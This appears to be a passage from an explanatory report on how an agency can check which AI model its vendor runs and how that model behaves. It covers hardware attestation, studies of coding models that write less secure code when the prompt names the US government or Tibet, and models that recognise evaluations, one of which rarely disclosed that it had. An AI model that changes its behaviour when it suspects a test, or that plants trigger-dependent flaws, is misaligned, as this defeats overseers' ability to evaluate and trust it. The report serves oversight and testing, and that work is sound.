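Hardware attestation checks which model is running without relying on its replies. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the server's operator can't secretly read or alter. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell AI chips can do this.

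A valid statement shows that a particular machine loaded particular code and a particular model. The fingerprint either matches or doesn't, so the test needs no statistical threshold. It can detect even slight compression, which the text-based tests usually missed. The buyer no longer has to trust the host's honesty but must trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a server by running an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without it. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial host works, the server produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, the server lost about 15% of its speed. If the 3% figure held for a host that spends $100,000 a year on servers, attestation would add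 about $3,000 a year. The experiment didn't measure the slowdown for large models, which run across many chips.

The main obstacle to hardware attestation is getting providers to adopt it. The host needs suitable chips and must offer customers the chips' statements about what software is running. Outsiders must also be able to inspect the software that runs the model, because a fingerprint of the code means little if nobody knows what the code does. Cryptographers have developed proofs that need no special chip, but these are still very slow for large models.

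In the benefits assistant, attestation would begin with the host, three companies away from the agency. The gateway and the software vendor would have to pass the statement along, and the agency would have to know that a summary came from the attested machine. Otherwise the gateway could send some requests to that machine and the rest elsewhere. The attested machine could sign every reply, but if the vendor's software then shortened or combined the replies, the signatures wouldn't match the text on the caseworker's screen. The agency would then also need the original replies or attestation of the vendor's software.

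Attestation doesn't show who developed a model. For a derived model, the agency first needs a lineage test to establish which base model it came from. A laboratory could run this test once on the vendor's weights and record their fingerprint, and attestation could then show that the host is still running those weights. This would stop a vendor from giving the laboratory one model and its customers another. A vendor that updates its model several times a day, as Cursor has described doing, would have to register each new fingerprint.

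### Chinese coding models and American government users

A fingerprint also isn't evidence of how a model behaves. An agency with a rule about model behavior still has to test for it, and the results can depend on which customer the prompt names.

In June 2026 the American defense contractor Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government than for an unnamed user. Its report, *What's in America's Code?*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The testers gave each model the same programming task and changed only the description of the customer, such as "for a United States federal agency". They scored the code for flaws an attacker could exploit.

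| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the customer was the US government |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

The full experiment used eight coding tasks, 27 descriptions of the customer, two languages and up to 15 repetitions. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but because of refusals only 1,016 received a vulnerability score, or about 200 for each model, spread over many tasks and customers. Booz Allen doesn't appear to have published margins of error, so the 5% increase for DeepSeek could well be chance. The increase for Qwen is much harder to attribute to chance.

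Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model on which Cursor's Composer 2 is based, performed best overall and wrote code of about the same quality for the US government, so the results don't support a simple division by country. Booz Allen says in its appendix that the Chinese models refused every China-related version of a set of sensitive government tasks but accepted otherwise identical versions about Russia. That is hard to reconcile with its chart of refusals on China-related tasks, which shows no model refusing more than 80% of the time.

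Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural because a real government employee would be unlikely to mention an FBI affiliation to a coding tool. Olejnik also thought Booz Allen had published too little evidence to prove a cause or to generalize about Chinese models. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is a best practice in testing. The AI researcher Lennart Heim found the study credible but thought the difference was probably small in practice. Heim partly answered the objection about prompts by noting that coding agents now read whole projects automatically, and that a license notice at the top of a file can name the agency that owns it.

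Booz Allen has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately, and Heim considered deliberate triggers of this kind "pretty implausible". More likely, training a model to follow Chinese political rules also affected its coding. A rule on behavior could prohibit insecure code without requiring the agency to prove a motive.

Where a model is hosted can also affect the test results. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the company had used the Chinese models online and had not downloaded them, although its report lists local hosting among the conditions it varied. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China differed consistently from those of a group of mostly Western models. The version hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference. An agency should therefore test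 the model on the host its vendor uses, because results from the developer's own service may not apply.

Two other studies ran the weights directly and still found an effect. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent 30,250 prompts to each model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without a trigger, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Another language model graded the code, and a person who checked 85 of its judgments found 91% of them accurate. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions of the customer, and about six could look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the repeated effect for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong is more convincing than any single figure.

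*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes an October experiment by the AI company Hirundo that graded code more strictly. The researchers had a small version of Qwen3-Coder build a web service that stores users' secrets, then attacked each working copy. The model built 190 services for each of several customers. Services for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. When the prompt also asked for secure code, services for the American contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer, but that comparison used only 70 services for each customer.

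The strength of the 19% result depends on the underlying rate of hackable services. If half of the Chinese contractor's 190 services were hackable, 19% more would mean 113 instead of 95, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. At a higher rate, the same percentage gap would be stronger evidence. Hirundo also sells a remedy, which it calls Westernization, and reported that its retrained version of the model no longer showed any of the gaps. The retrained model could pass a test of behavior and still break a rule on origin, because Alibaba developed its base model.

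*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), which used a different design, found no such effect. It covered 5,355 trials on seven models, including DeepSeek and Qwen models, with some prompts describing customers in eight sectors, including defense and government. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the code from neutral prompts and 11.4% from prompts that named a sector, a difference that chance could explain. The study didn't compare American with Chinese customers, so it doesn't contradict Booz Allen or Hirundo, but it suggests that mentioning defense work isn't enough to make code less secure.

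*SecDrift* also shows that test results depend heavily on the grader. The researchers checked 90 programs by hand in categories where the scanners had found nothing, and 24 were vulnerable. Booz Allen also reported that standard scanners missed many of the flaws it found. An agency that relied on such a scanner could conclude that a model was safe when the scanner couldn't detect the model's mistakes.

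Insecure code is poor evidence of where a model came from. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, described tests of four recent American models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They solved 83% to 95% of 200 coding tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was designed to test for. An agency that saw similar flaws in a product could not infer that the product contained a Chinese model.

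### How many tests are enough?

Because a model's replies vary, one good answer shows very little. Booz Allen says most companies' acceptance tests run each version of a prompt only once. Suppose an agency wants to detect the difference CrowdStrike reported, between 19% and 27.2% vulnerable code. If it tested 50 programs for each customer, it would expect about 10 vulnerable programs for one and 14 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 410 programs for each customer, or 820 in total.

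The agency would also have to choose the right comparison. A test that named a neutral customer would have missed the problem Booz Allen reported, and one that named only the federal government would miss a problem triggered by a mention of Tibet. An agency can't try every phrase, but it can begin with the instructions, file headers and project names that its vendor sends to the model.

### Models that suspect a test

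Even a large and careful test may not represent normal use if the model can recognize it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently, but it makes good results weaker evidence of how the model will behave in normal use.

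Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. In earlier testing by the institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article by the AI policy think tank IAPS. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the American model in Booz Allen's comparison. There is no sign that it recognized those coding tasks as tests, but it could have done so and still replied normally.

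A dishonest provider that recognizes a test has to send it to another model to cheat, and hardware attestation would reveal that substitution. Attestation wouldn't help if the model itself recognized the test and changed its behavior, because the same weights would be running whether or not it was being tested.

Grading real work helps with both problems. The agency could draw 200 summaries at random from last month's files and have experienced caseworkers check them against the originals. Because the sample is drawn after the summaries are written, neither the provider nor the model could have given those files special treatment. At 20 minutes a summary and the same hourly rate, this would cost about $6,300 a month. It would find common errors but probably miss rare ones. If one summary in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake, a sample of 200 would have an 18% chance of including at least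 one.
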